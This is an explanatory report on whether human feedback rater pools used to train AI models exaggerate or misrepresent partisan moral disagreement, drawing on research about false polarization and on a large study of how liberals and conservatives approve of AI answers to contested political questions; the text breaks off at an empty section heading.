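# Do Human Feedback Rater Pools Exaggerate or Misrepresent Partisan Moral Disagreement?

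## What do rater pools do, and what would count as exaggeration?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their responses. A developer, or a data company working for one, recruits people to compare responses, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more of what those people favoured. A rater pool is the group of people recruited to judge AI outputs or other texts, for training or evaluation. Raters will mostly agree about arithmetic or spelling, but they will disagree about whether abortion should be legal, in the United States partly along party lines.

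*False polarization*, a review of the psychological research by Fernbach and Van Boven (2021), finds that American partisans consistently overestimate how far apart they are. If raters bring that error to their work, the data could show a wider moral divide than the real one. Having hardly any conservatives in the pool can also distort the data. Buyers have begun to care about neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors in July 2025 and that companies now tune their models against neutrality tests. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports matching guidance for military buyers.

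### From one choice to a trained model

Raters compare responses to prompts such as "Should abortion be legal?", which Stray and colleagues included in a large evaluation of AI answers. After its initial training, a language model only continues text, so developers first train it on examples of questions with answers. The model then writes two responses to the abortion question. Response A might give a short paragraph to each side, while Response B might argue that abortion should be legal. A rater reads both and picks the one they think is better, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. A rating instead scores one response alone, for instance from 1 to 5.

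Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that developers usually train on comparisons and keep any ratings they collect as supplementary information. Some interfaces ask how much better the preferred answer is. An early one offered eight grades of preference with no option for a tie, but its designers reduced each judgment to a win or loss before training. A rater who slightly prefers answer A and one who finds answer B abhorrent can therefore produce the same training label.

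Aggregation turns many raters' judgments into one label or score using a rule such as a majority vote or a mean. If 65 of 100 raters choose A, a majority vote records "A". When only one rater judges each comparison, the pooling happens later, when the developer fits a single model to all the raters' labels.

That single model is the reward model, which learns from preference labels to predict which responses raters favour. It gives each response a score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formulation, in which the predicted chance that raters prefer one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. In the last step, the language model writes many responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce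 responses like the high-scoring ones. If raters preferred two-sided answers to advocacy in the abortion comparisons, the finished model will tend to give two-sided answers on abortion, and quite possibly on gun control as well.

Lambert describes preference modelling as, at best, reducing something with many dimensions to one number. Raters who choose response A over response B all contribute the same label, whatever their reasons. One may prefer A's prose, and another may oppose abortion. A third may agree with B but choose A because the instructions asked for neutrality. A fourth may suspect that B came from a liberal company and penalize it for that.

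Outsiders know little about how rater pools work inside AI companies. The buyer and the data company agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases, but Lambert says it is an open question whether professional raters follow those instructions or their own values. He also asks how many people it takes to represent a population, and whether developers should treat disagreement among raters as noise or as a signal. As of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Outsiders also don't know what share of preference labels now comes from AI judges, although the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive asset. Evidence about political error in rater pools therefore comes mostly from related fields, and most of it is American.

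### False polarization and its relatives

False polarization is the overestimation of how far apart two political groups' views are. Fernbach and Van Boven call the name somewhat misleading, since the groups do differ, just by less than people think. Many researchers add that people also overestimate how ideologically consistent their opponents are, and *How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions* includes this second error in its definition.

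A study of abortion views described by Fernbach and Van Boven shows both. Researchers gave pro-life and pro-choice participants scenarios in which the woman's situation was either sympathetic or unsympathetic. Participants judged each case and then guessed how the other side would judge it. They substantially overestimated how extreme the other side was. Pro-choice participants also expected pro-life participants to treat the sympathetic and unsympathetic cases much alike, but pro-life participants judged them differently.

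A pro-choice participant's guess about how pro-life people would judge one of those cases is a perception of the other group's views, whereas a meta-perception is a belief about what another group thinks of one's own. In *Why partisans feel hated*, Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024) asked Democrats how a typical Republican would rate Democrats on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and asked Republicans how a typical Democrat would rate Republicans. Just before the 2020 presidential election, Republicans' actual average rating of Democrats was about 18, so a Democrat who guessed 5 overestimated the hostility by about 13 points. On average, the guesses in this panel were close to the truth before the election but overestimated the hostility after it.

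*The evolving study of political polarization*, a review of the field, uses "meta-perceptions" for any assumption about what the opposing side thinks. The narrower sense, beliefs about what the other side thinks of one's own, is more useful for studying raters because the two kinds of belief would distort ratings in different ways. A rater who misjudges Republicans' views on abortion may mislabel a response when asked what Republicans would accept. A rater who feels despised by Republicans may be harsher on anything that sounds Republican.

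People can also be wrong about who makes up the other party. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites a survey in which respondents guessed that 32% of Democrats are gay, lesbian or bisexual; the true figure was 6%. Anyone asked to imagine "a typical Democrat" may start from a similarly inaccurate picture.

These are all errors in what people believe about others, while a preference label records which response a rater prefers. A Democrat with badly mistaken beliefs about Republicans can still compare two answers on abortion and honestly record a personal preference. False polarization reaches training data only if those beliefs affect the labels, for example when a task requires raters to guess other people's views or when raters suspect where a response came from.

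### Why a pool can look divided or one-sided

Raters sometimes do differ in how they judge responses, which need not match how they judge an issue such as abortion. Stray and colleagues found that people who disagree strongly about an issue often agree about which AI answer to it is good. Abortion was one of the harder cases. Among people on the conservative side, approval was 26% lower for an answer that gave each side a paragraph than for one that argued their own position. Participants did not know which model had produced the text or how the researchers had prompted it, and the researchers attributed the largest losses to dislike of seeing the other side included at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Correcting misperceptions would not remove an objection like that, and a pool that includes it is recording a real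 difference.

A source penalty is the drop in a rating caused by attributing the same text to the other side. An opponent of abortion who marks down Response B because of its argument is expressing a real difference in values. If the same person would have rated the same words higher under a conservative byline, the difference between the two ratings is a source penalty. Raters for model training rarely see a byline, but they may guess the source. Perceived slant is the party or side that a rater thinks a response favours, and it can be wrong. For example, people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which is called the hostile media effect. To isolate a source penalty, an experimenter has to show identical text to randomly assigned groups and change only the attribution.

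Raters may guess wrongly about the other side when a task requires them to guess. A rater told to prefer "the response both sides would find fair" has to estimate a stranger's reaction. Some projects openly ask raters to label an item as they think a member of another group would, which researchers call vicarious annotation. Wrong guesses are easy to confuse with hostility, but they are weak evidence of it. *How opinion variation among in-groups can skew perceptions of ideological polarization* points out that questions about a named out-group, such as "the typical Republican", mix up what respondents perceive with how much they dislike that group and how much they want to cheer for their own. The paper also shows that inflated perceptions can arise without any dislike, because the variation of opinion within people's own group affects how they perceive opinions.

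Finally, the pool may contain the wrong mix of people. Stray and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and their pilot samples skewed liberal. For the main study they set quotas of 45% conservative, 15% moderate and 40% liberal. After the liberal and moderate places filled within a few days, the team reopened the survey to conservatives alone and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00. A project that took whoever arrived first would probably have ended up with a liberal pool, even if every member answered honestly and without guessing.

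### Exaggeration and misrepresentation

The partisan gap is the difference between the average judgments of two political groups on the same item. A pool exaggerates disagreement when the gap measured in it exceeds the real gap. It misrepresents disagreement when the pooled label is inaccurate, or when a single label hides a split between the groups. Some invented numbers for Responses A and B show that these faults can occur separately.

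| Hypothetical pool | Democrats choosing B | Republicans choosing B | Partisan gap | Whole pool choosing B | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, source hidden | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 35% | A |
| Equal numbers, B attributed to a Democratic group | 70% | 0% | 70 points | 35% | A |
| Nine Democrats to each Republican, source hidden | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 55% | B |
| Equal numbers, no split between parties | 35% | 35% | 0 points | 35% | A |

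Attributing B to a Democratic group exaggerates the gap, widening it from 50 points to 70. The pooled share stays at 35% because the two parties moved by equal amounts in opposite directions. There is no reason to expect real shifts to cancel exactly, and when they don't, the exaggeration changes the pooled result too. Filling the pool with Democrats leaves the gap accurate but reverses the majority label. In the last row the parties agree completely, but the aggregated record is identical to that of a pool split by 50 points, so someone with only the aggregate couldn't tell the two pools apart.

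A researcher who suspects exaggeration therefore needs to measure the same gap twice on the same responses, once under working conditions and once with the suspected error removed. Testing for misrepresentation instead requires knowing who the raters were, how each group voted, and whom the pool is supposed to represent. Whom it should represent is partly a choice, and the "right" label would differ for American adults, the product's users and the whole world. Even within one population, a majority vote is only one view of what a fair summary would be. A pool can also understate disagreement. Raters who prefer balanced answers because they were instructed to will show a smaller gap than their own values would produce.

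A clean measurement of partisan moral disagreement requires raters to report their own judgments, because guesses about other people's views bring in false polarization. Raters should not know the source of a response, because a penalty for the source would otherwise count as a difference in values. Hiding the source only partly works, since a reader of Response B can guess its politics from the first sentence. The raters from each side should also be representative of that side, since a handful of unusually liberal Republicans would make the gap look small.

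The evaluation by Stray and colleagues comes close. Its 7,434 participants gave first-person ratings, knowing that an AI had written the text but not which model. Political quotas helped, but the participants were still online volunteers, mostly women, with an average age of 40. The study also grouped people by their position on each issue instead of by party. Many participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. The gap between supporters and opponents of legal abortion will therefore usually be wider than the gap between Democrats and Republicans, since each party includes people on both sides. Participants also rated single responses, whereas training relies mainly on comparisons between responses. To call a training pool's gap exaggerated, a researcher would still need that pool's own labels for the same responses, sorted by the raters' politics.

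## How much do partisans overestimate their moral differences?

Most studies that compare people's guesses about their opponents with the opponents' own answers are about policies such as taxation or immigration. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) asked about moral values instead.

### Moral values, guessed and reported

Graham and his co-authors used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five groups. Psychologists call harm and fairness "individualizing" because they concern the treatment of individuals. They call loyalty, authority and purity "binding" because these help hold a group together. Earlier research had found that American liberals care more than conservatives about the individualizing concerns and that conservatives care more about the binding ones.

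The participants were 2,212 American visitors to Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take part in psychological research. Of these, 1,174 called themselves liberal, 538 moderate and 500 conservative. The questionnaire had two parts, both using six-point scales. In one, participants rated how relevant various considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong, and in the other, they rated agreement with moral statements. Each part came in three versions, to be answered as oneself, as "a typical liberal" or as "a typical conservative", and each participant received four of the six versions at random. Most participants therefore gave their own answers as well as guessing how a typical liberal or conservative would answer.

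Participants overestimated, for example, how much liberals and conservatives differ on the relevance of harm. People answering as a typical liberal averaged 3.77 and people answering as a typical conservative averaged 2.46, a predicted gap of 1.31 points. Actual liberals averaged 4.00 and actual conservatives 3.43, a gap of 0.57, so the predicted gap was about 2.3 times the real one. The exaggeration came from the estimates for conservatives, which were 0.97 points too low. The estimates for liberals were also 0.23 points too low, which narrowed the predicted gap a little.

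Participants got the direction of the differences right for all five foundations but overestimated the size of each one. The relevance scores show that how much they overestimated depended on who was guessing.

| Concern | Actual gap | Predicted by liberals | Predicted by moderates | Predicted by conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.57 | 1.78 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.67 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
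| Loyalty | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Authority | 0.43 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 1.53 |

Liberals were the least accurate overall. On average, they underestimated conservatives' concern for harm and fairness by about one standard deviation, roughly twice moderates' error and nearly three times conservatives' error about their own side. Conservatives estimated the difference between the two groups on harm almost perfectly, but this was partly luck, because they underestimated both groups by similar amounts. On authority and purity, conservatives exaggerated the difference at least as much as liberals did.

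More surprisingly, people also caricatured their own side. Liberals thought the typical liberal cared more about harm and fairness than liberals do, and less about loyalty, authority and purity. Conservatives underestimated the typical conservative's concern for harm. Moderates, who have less reason to disparage either side, held much the same stereotypes, so hostility to opponents can't explain all of these misjudgments.

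The volunteers were not nationally representative, and too many of the conservatives called themselves only slightly conservative. This would make the real gap look small and the guesses look exaggerated. Graham and colleagues therefore compared the guesses with both the average and the most extreme liberals and conservatives in their sample, then made the same two comparisons using a nationally representative telephone survey of 1,001 people. The guesses exaggerated the gap between the average liberal and conservative in both datasets. In the volunteer sample, the predicted gap was wider than even the gap between self-described *extreme* liberals and conservatives on all ten scores.

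These checks deal with the actual answers, but the guesses all came from the volunteers. The researchers acknowledge that a conservative who visits such a website may live among liberals and know them unusually well. The finding that conservatives guess better is therefore less certain than the finding that everyone exaggerates, and it may not apply to conservatives in general.

Partisans sometimes miss a real moral difference and imagine another, rather than exaggerating one that exists. In research using moral dilemmas, *Beyond Trolleyology* separates how strongly people's choices respond to consequences from how strongly they respond to moral norms. It reports that liberals answering for themselves were more sensitive to consequences than conservatives, while the two groups did not reliably differ in their sensitivity to norms. When participants answered for typical members of each side,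 they saw no difference on consequences, and each side expected its own members to respect norms more than the other side's, by 0.45 to 0.83 standard deviations. Shrinking everyone's guesses by a fixed factor would not correct this kind of error.

### Beliefs about blatant wrongs

People may disagree about purity or authority without thinking each other wicked. In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024) asked about acts that almost everyone condemns. In an online survey, 240 Democrats and 106 Republicans marked seven acts, including homicide, embezzlement and watching child pornography, as acceptable or immoral. They then predicted how the average Democrat and the average Republican would mark them. On average, participants called 6.60 of the seven acts immoral. They expected the average member of their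 own party to call 6.62 immoral and the average opponent to call 5.28 immoral.

In a follow-up survey, 515 Democrats and 185 Republicans estimated what percentage of each party accepts six of these acts. On average, they guessed about 23% for the other party and 13% for their own. In a separate representative survey of 641 partisans, fewer than 5% on either side called any one of the acts acceptable.

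The gap between 5% and 23% overstates the partisan part of the error. The researchers note that people often guess too high when asked what share of a population has some trait. Participants' guesses about their own party, which were at least 8 points too high, suggest the size of that effect here. The partisan part is the additional 10 points or so in their guesses about opponents, which is still a large error about matters as basic as embezzlement and animal abuse.

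The participants may also have been insulting the other party instead of reporting what they believed. To test this, Puryear and colleagues offered half of them a $0.50 bonus for estimates within 5% of the truth. Guesses about opponents fell by about 3 points, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Fifty cents is a small incentive, though the researchers cite earlier work in which larger ones made little difference.

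Even so, the average participant believed that more than three quarters of opponents condemn these acts. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* reports that Democrats and Republicans view each other as more unintelligent than immoral. A rater who distrusts the other side may therefore doubt its reasoning more than its decency.

### Beliefs about the other side's hostility

The guesses described so far are about the other side's views. In *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020) measured meta-perceptions, which are guesses about how the other side sees one's own. They used a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and a convenience sample of 2,707 whom they surveyed repeatedly. According to *The Divide Between Political Parties Feels Big*, a Behavioral Scientist article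 by members of the team, participants rated how much they liked each party and how evolved and civilized its members seemed. They then estimated how the average member of the other party would rate the participants' own party and its members.

Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanized each other about equally, and both believed the other side's hostility was about twice as strong as it was. Strong liberals and strong conservatives overestimated this hostility more than moderates in their parties did. At least 70% of each party overestimated the other's dislike and dehumanization, according to *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*, the Annenberg School for Communication's account of the study.

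Landry, Ihm and colleagues (2021), in *Metadehumanization erodes democratic norms during the 2020 presidential election*, repeated the dehumanization questions with online workers around that election. Participants rated each party from 0 (least evolved) to 100 (most evolved). Just before the result, Republicans rated Democrats about 20 points below their own party, but Democrats believed the gap was 50. Democrats rated Republicans about 31 points below their own party, and Republicans believed the gap was 52. Both sides overestimated how much the other dehumanized them, although Democrats in this sample did dehumanize the other party more than Republicans did.

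Some of partisans' errors about each other are optimistic. *Asymmetric Moral Metaperceptions*, a preprint, reports four studies of how people think the other side views their morals. Liberals underestimated how much conservatives credit them with binding values such as loyalty, while conservatives overestimated how much liberals credit them with individualizing values such as compassion. The conservatives' error fits the 2012 results, in which liberals greatly underestimated conservatives' concern for harm and fairness. Conservatives apparently don't realize how little of that concern liberals see.

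The accuracy of meta-perceptions also changes with events. In the 2020 election panel from Lees and colleagues, the median overestimate of the other side's dislike rose from about 4 points before the vote to 7 points after it. This was mostly because actual dislike fell by about 3 points, while participants' guesses rose by only about 1 point. People could therefore become less accurate even if their guesses stayed the same.

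An error of 4 to 7 points looks small compared with a doubling, probably in part because the studies scored exaggeration differently. Landry's measure, which follows Moore-Berg's, uses the difference between opponents' ratings of the two parties, so a participant who overestimates how highly opponents think of themselves also counts as exaggerating. Lees and colleagues counted only opponents' ratings of the participant's own party.

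Comparing different people can also give different results from tracking the same people over time. People who often posted about politics online were no less accurate than people who seldom did, while those who posted more after the election than before it became slightly more accurate, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.064). Dislike of the other party was more consistently linked to error. People who disliked the other party more had more exaggerated meta-perceptions, and those who warmed to it over those weeks also became more accurate.

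Competition seems to matter too. *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2020) reports seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 people in all. Participants consistently overestimated how negatively another group would view their own group's behaviour when the groups were competing, but not when they were cooperating. They made the same mistake about what members of their own group would think.

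### Does asking about a "typical" partisan create the exaggeration?

Moore-Berg's survey also asked about policy. On a scale from 0 (completely closed borders) to 100 (completely open borders), Republicans averaged 25 and Democrats 61. Members of both parties thought the gap was about twice as large, according to Behavioral Scientist. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl also included border control in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes* (2024), but they reached a very different result by asking a different question.

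The five studies surveyed 9,405 American adults. Participants who answered the political questions gave their own position on abortion access, border control or gun control on an 11-point scale. They then placed tokens on the same scale to show where they thought 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans would stand. For each party, the mean of a participant's tokens shows where they think the average member stands, and the standard deviation shows how much they think members differ.

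Participants seemed to understand the task. They bunched the tokens at opposite ends when asked how devoted Red Sox and Yankees fans view the two baseball teams, and spread them widely around the middle when asked whether Americans and Canadians prefer blue or pink.

The study with the most representative sample surveyed 2,069 adults, using quotas to match the population. On average, participants did not exaggerate the other party's extremity. Democrats' estimates of the average Republican were off by 0.07 points, and Republicans' estimates of the average Democrat were off by 0.02. The only clear exaggeration was in Republicans' estimates of their own party, which were off by a quarter of a point.

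Participants were much worse at estimating the diversity of views within each party. Democrats underestimated the standard deviation of Republicans' views by 1.46 points, and Republicans underestimated that of Democrats' views by 1.59. They were nearly as wrong about their own parties. Overall, participants estimated less than half the actual diversity. A Democrat who places the average Republican correctly but pictures all Republicans close to that average will still conclude that hardly any of them support legal abortion.

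The average error was near zero because about as many participants underestimated the average partisan's extremity as overestimated it, and their errors cancelled out. An individual's guess could still be far off.

To test the effect of the usual question, Dias and colleagues randomly assigned some participants in another study to give a single answer for each party and others to place tokens.

| Measure | Gap between the parties, on an 11-point scale |
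|---|---|
| Single answer for each party | 5.7 to 6.4 points |
| Mean of the placed tokens | 4.8 to 5.2 points |
| Actual gap | 3.0 to 3.7 points |

The proposed explanation is that people answer by recalling examples, and extreme partisans come to mind most easily. Someone giving a single answer can stop at the first example, while someone with 20 tokens to place has to keep thinking and recalls more moderate people. Participants tended to place tokens for extreme partisans first, for their own party as well as the other, which supports this explanation. If so, the single answer measures a stereotype more than a considered view of the whole party.

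But the tokens did not remove all of the exaggeration in that study. Even the smallest gap in the token estimates was more than a point wider than the largest actual gap. Changing the question removed roughly two fifths of the overestimate, based on the midpoint of each range. That study's participants were online workers, whereas the near-perfect averages came from the quota sample. Rater pools recruited from similar online platforms may resemble the workers more than the quota sample.

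In the same study, some of the participants placing tokens could earn money for accuracy, which tested whether they meant their answers. Payment made their estimates of the average partisan less extreme in some cases, with estimated shifts between 0.02 and 1.78 points, so part of the apparent exaggeration may be a show of support for their own side. Payment had no effect on the spread of the tokens, so people seem to really believe that the parties are that uniform.

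Of the earlier findings, the claim that people imagine a policy divide twice its real size is the most open to doubt, because it rests on single answers about the same sort of issue. Graham and his co-authors also asked about a "typical" liberal or conservative, and participants might well have exaggerated less if they had placed tokens instead. The researchers foresaw that some participants would picture a party-line prototype, and partly for that reason they compared the guesses with the extremes. The guesses overshot those too. The wording also can't easily explain why liberals erred more than conservatives about harm, because everyone read the same instructions.

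The objection applies to the survey about "the average Democrat" but not to Puryear's percentages, which come from asking participants how many opponents hold a view. The findings on hostility also rest on questions about an average or typical opponent, but Dias and his co-authors tested policy views, not feelings, so their result does not show how much a better question would reduce the doubling.

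### Why people get each other wrong

Fernbach and Van Boven's review attributes false polarization to categorical thinking, oversimplification and emotional amplification. Categorical thinking means sorting a range of opinion into two groups, which makes the groups seem further apart and the people within each seem more alike. The token results fit categorical thinking well, especially because people also portrayed their own party as more uniform than it is.

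Oversimplification means reducing the other side's position to something cruder than it is, as the pro-choice participants did in the abortion study described earlier. Emotional amplification means strong feelings about politics make the conflict seem more extreme. This would help explain why committed partisans, and people who dislike the other party most, tend to have the worst meta-perceptions, but it doesn't explain why moderates share the stereotypes. I suspect no single mechanism will explain all of these results.

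### What this predicts for raters

These studies suggest that raters will misjudge the other side mainly when a task makes them guess what others think. A rater who has to choose the answer that "both sides would find fair" will probably overestimate how extreme opponents are, and will more reliably overestimate how much they agree with each other. Liberal raters may assume that conservatives care little about suffering or unfairness, and so reject an answer that many conservatives would have accepted. Asking conservatives to speak for conservatives may help less than hoped, because people stereotype their own side too. Bonuses for accuracy also seem unlikely to help much, since they made little difference in the two experiments that tried them. Studies of vicarious annotation test such guesses directly.

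The date of collection could also matter. If meta-perceptions shift within weeks of an election, a project that asks raters to predict the other side's reaction might get different labels from the same people in October and December.

Raters' mistaken beliefs about the other side can also affect how they rate responses that describe it. Suppose a user asks why many Republicans oppose abortion, and one response attributes their opposition to concern about harm to a vulnerable being. A liberal rater who thinks conservatives care little about harm may find this too flattering and prefer a response that mentions only tradition and religious authority. The rater is honestly reporting their own judgment of accuracy, but that judgment depends on a false belief about Republicans.

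Most first-person ratings do not depend on what raters believe about the other side, and the 2012 study gives some evidence that people can keep those beliefs separate from their own moral views. Largely the same volunteers showed a partisan gap of 0.57 points on the relevance of harm when they answered for themselves and 1.31 points when they answered for others. A developer who collected only the volunteers' answers for themselves would have recorded the smaller gap, however distorted their beliefs about each other were. Puryear's participants likewise condemned nearly all of the seven acts themselves but doubted that their opponents would.

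Beliefs about opponents could still affect first-person ratings indirectly, through dislike. Dias and colleagues found that people who saw the other party as more extreme or more uniform also felt colder towards it, and Puryear and colleagues found that people who thought opponents accepted more wrongs were less willing to talk to them. These are correlations, and the dislike may well come before the beliefs. Even if the beliefs do cause dislike, it would change a preference label only if one of the responses reminded the rater of the other side.

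## How far apart are partisans when they rate AI answers?

Two large American studies asked people to judge AI answers to political questions for themselves, not to guess what the other side thought. Stray and colleagues measured how much people with opposing positions approved of the same answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) measured perceived slant by asking Democrats and Republicans which way an answer leaned. Neither team collected preference labels for training, but their participants' task closely resembled a rater's.

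### Twenty issues and 1,600 answers

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that depend more on values than on facts, such as abortion, gun control, the death penalty and school vouchers. For each issue, they searched past opinion polls for a question that captured the main disagreement, and used each participant's answer to assign them to a side. Anyone who favoured the death penalty for convicted murderers was counted as conservative on that issue, even if they called themselves a liberal. In the results below, "conservatives" and "liberals" are people who took the conservative or liberal position on the issue being discussed.

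The questions for the AI models came from Reddit and were lightly edited. Each issue had ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly charged for or against the policy. One neutral question asked for opinions on gun control, while a charged one asked whether immigration officers could arrest a neighbour who had slammed his door while speaking Spanish.

Each question received eight responses of at most about 150 words, for a total of 1,600. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each wrote a default answer with minimal instructions. GPT also wrote a one-sided answer for each position, with instructions to state the arguments as facts and not attribute them to "supporters". It then condensed the two one-sided answers into a balanced one with a short opening, equally long paragraphs for the two sides, and a closing about the trade-offs. The "for" side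 came first in the balanced answers to half of the questions on each issue.

Each participant received four issues at random. For each issue, they stated their own position, read one AI response and rated how much they agreed with seven statements about it, including "I approve of this AI response". The 7,434 participants gave 208,152 ratings in total, which the researchers released as a dataset named PARETO.

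The researchers converted the five-point scale to numbers, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", and averaged each side's answers. An approval score of 0.75 means people agreed with the statement on average, and 0.5 means they averaged "neither agree nor disagree", not that half of them approved. Each of the eight kinds of response had about 3,700 readings, so the overall averages are reliable. Each kind had fewer than 200 readings on any single issue, split between the two sides, so results for particular issues are less reliable.

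### How much the two sides approved

| Response | Conservatives' approval | Liberals' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Liberal argument (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
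| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

(These are averages over the 20 issues. Rounding explains the small mismatch in Llama's row.)

The two sides' ratings of one-sided answers differed by slightly more than one step on the five-point scale, which is a large gap. More surprisingly, people who read an argument against their own position, stated as plain fact, still gave it an average rating close to "neither agree nor disagree".

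An average near the middle can hide a group of readers who strongly disliked an answer, so it helps to look at the lowest scores. The researchers counted a response as disliked when a participant's mean score over all seven statements was 0.25 or lower. Participants disliked one-sided answers in 14% of readings, default answers in 7% and balanced answers in 4%. If about half the people who read a one-sided answer opposed its position, then fewer than a third of those opponents disliked it that much, even if all the dislike came from them.

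Balanced answers pleased both sides almost equally. Their even layout did not guarantee this, since one side might have distrusted AI more or thought GPT had chosen weak arguments for its position. On average, each side's approval was only 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for an answer that argued its own case. On every issue, at least one kind of response scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, the best responses reached 0.70 with both.

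Liberals liked the default answers more than conservatives did, except for Grok's. GPT's answers had the widest gap, and their score of 0.72 among liberals was not far below that of an openly liberal argument. But the lean varied by issue, and most of the default answers on school vouchers and hate speech did better with conservatives. Grok's average gap was tiny partly because opposite leans offset each other. Its answers leaned liberal on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income but conservative on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy.

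### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues use these scores to define political neutrality. They propose that the neutral answer to a contested question is the one with maximum equal approval, meaning that both sides approve of it equally and as much as possible.

The definition has two steps. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the approval scores that the two sides give to a response y. The first step discards any response that another response beats, where "beats" means that it scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The responses that remain form the Pareto frontier, P. On the frontier, raising one side's approval always means lowering the other's. The second step picks the response on the frontier with the smallest imbalance:

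y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, over all responses y in P

The averages in the table show why both steps matter. Grok's default answer and the balanced answer have the same gap, 0.01, so the two can't be ranked by gap alone. But the balanced answer scores higher with both sides, which removes Grok's from the frontier. Gemini's and Llama's defaults also drop out, since Claude's beats Gemini's and GPT's beats Llama's. Of the five answers that remain (the two one-sided arguments, the balanced answer, and the defaults from Claude and GPT), the balanced answer has by far the smallest gap.

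In theory, a response with maximum equal approval always exists if small changes in wording produce small changes in approval and each side has a response it likes better than the other side does. The frontier is then a continuous, falling line that crosses the line of equal approval exactly once. In practice, researchers can only test a handful of responses and pick the best, which Stray and colleagues did for each issue. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and had maximum equal approval on 12, while no other kind of response had it on more than three. Measuring imbalance by the ratio of the scores, or choosing the response with the highest minimum score, also put the balanced answer first on 12 issues.

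The argument for this definition is that neutrality exists to keep the trust of people who disagree, and participants who approved of a response tended to say they trusted the AI and would use it again. One objection is that people can approve of something false. Stray and colleagues expect each side to punish misleading arguments from the other, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave that for future work. Another objection is that the rule gives both sides equal weight regardless of their size or power. They reply that this protects minorities, and that people often dispute which side is the powerful one.

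Pooling the two sides' scores would hide the split between them, as it did in the invented pools earlier. With equal numbers of raters on each side, each one-sided argument would average 0.61, about the same as Grok's default, which got middling scores from both sides.

### Why people approve of answers they disagree with

Participants explained each rating in their own words, and their comments suggest that many judged an answer by a different standard from the one they applied to the issue. The researchers listed common reasons and had an AI model mark which ones appeared in each comment. Among people who liked a balanced answer, 66% praised its even-handed presentation and 40% praised its impartiality even where it disagreed with them. Only 10% said it agreed with their view, compared with 36% of those who liked a one-sided answer. One participant wrote of Gemini's answer on the minimum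 wage, "I didn't think of it that way before."

Someone can hold a firm view on gun control and still want an AI model to explain both positions clearly. If raters judge answers by that standard, their labels will show less conflict than their opinions do. But the standard may weaken when questions are politically charged. Approval fell significantly on such questions, especially for default answers, so a project that collected only calm, survey-like questions would probably record higher approval than users would give in practice.

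Partisans were less willing to hear both sides on some issues. Conservatives' 26% loss on abortion was one large drop. Another was among liberals on moving money from the police to social services, where their approval was 14% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that argued their position. The two sides also found it harder to agree on an answer about healthcare.

The comments only partly support the researchers' view that such losses occur because people dislike seeing the other side included. Across all 20 issues, 10% of the people who disliked a balanced answer complained of false balance, while 45% called it one-sided or unbalanced. These percentages come from only about 150 comments and are not specific to abortion. Still, some people apparently saw bias in two paragraphs of equal length, as the hostile media effect predicts. Their ratings reflect how they perceived the text,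 so a developer would be wrong to treat them as evidence of a moral objection.

### Sides that don't follow party lines

Left-right differences explained only part of the variation in opinions on these issues. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions along which people's answers vary. The direction that explained the most variation ran from liberal to conservative, as expected. A second, independent direction explained almost as much, and positions on labour unions and the death penalty were more closely tied to it than to the left-right direction.

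A majority of participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others. There was still a left-right pattern, since liberal positions on different issues tended to go together. With only four answers per person, the analysis shows opinion only roughly, and some of the visible clusters of participants result from the study's design.

A rater's party is therefore an imperfect guide to whether they will object to an answer. A rater pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still contain far more supporters than opponents of the death penalty.

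### What Democrats and Republicans see as slanted

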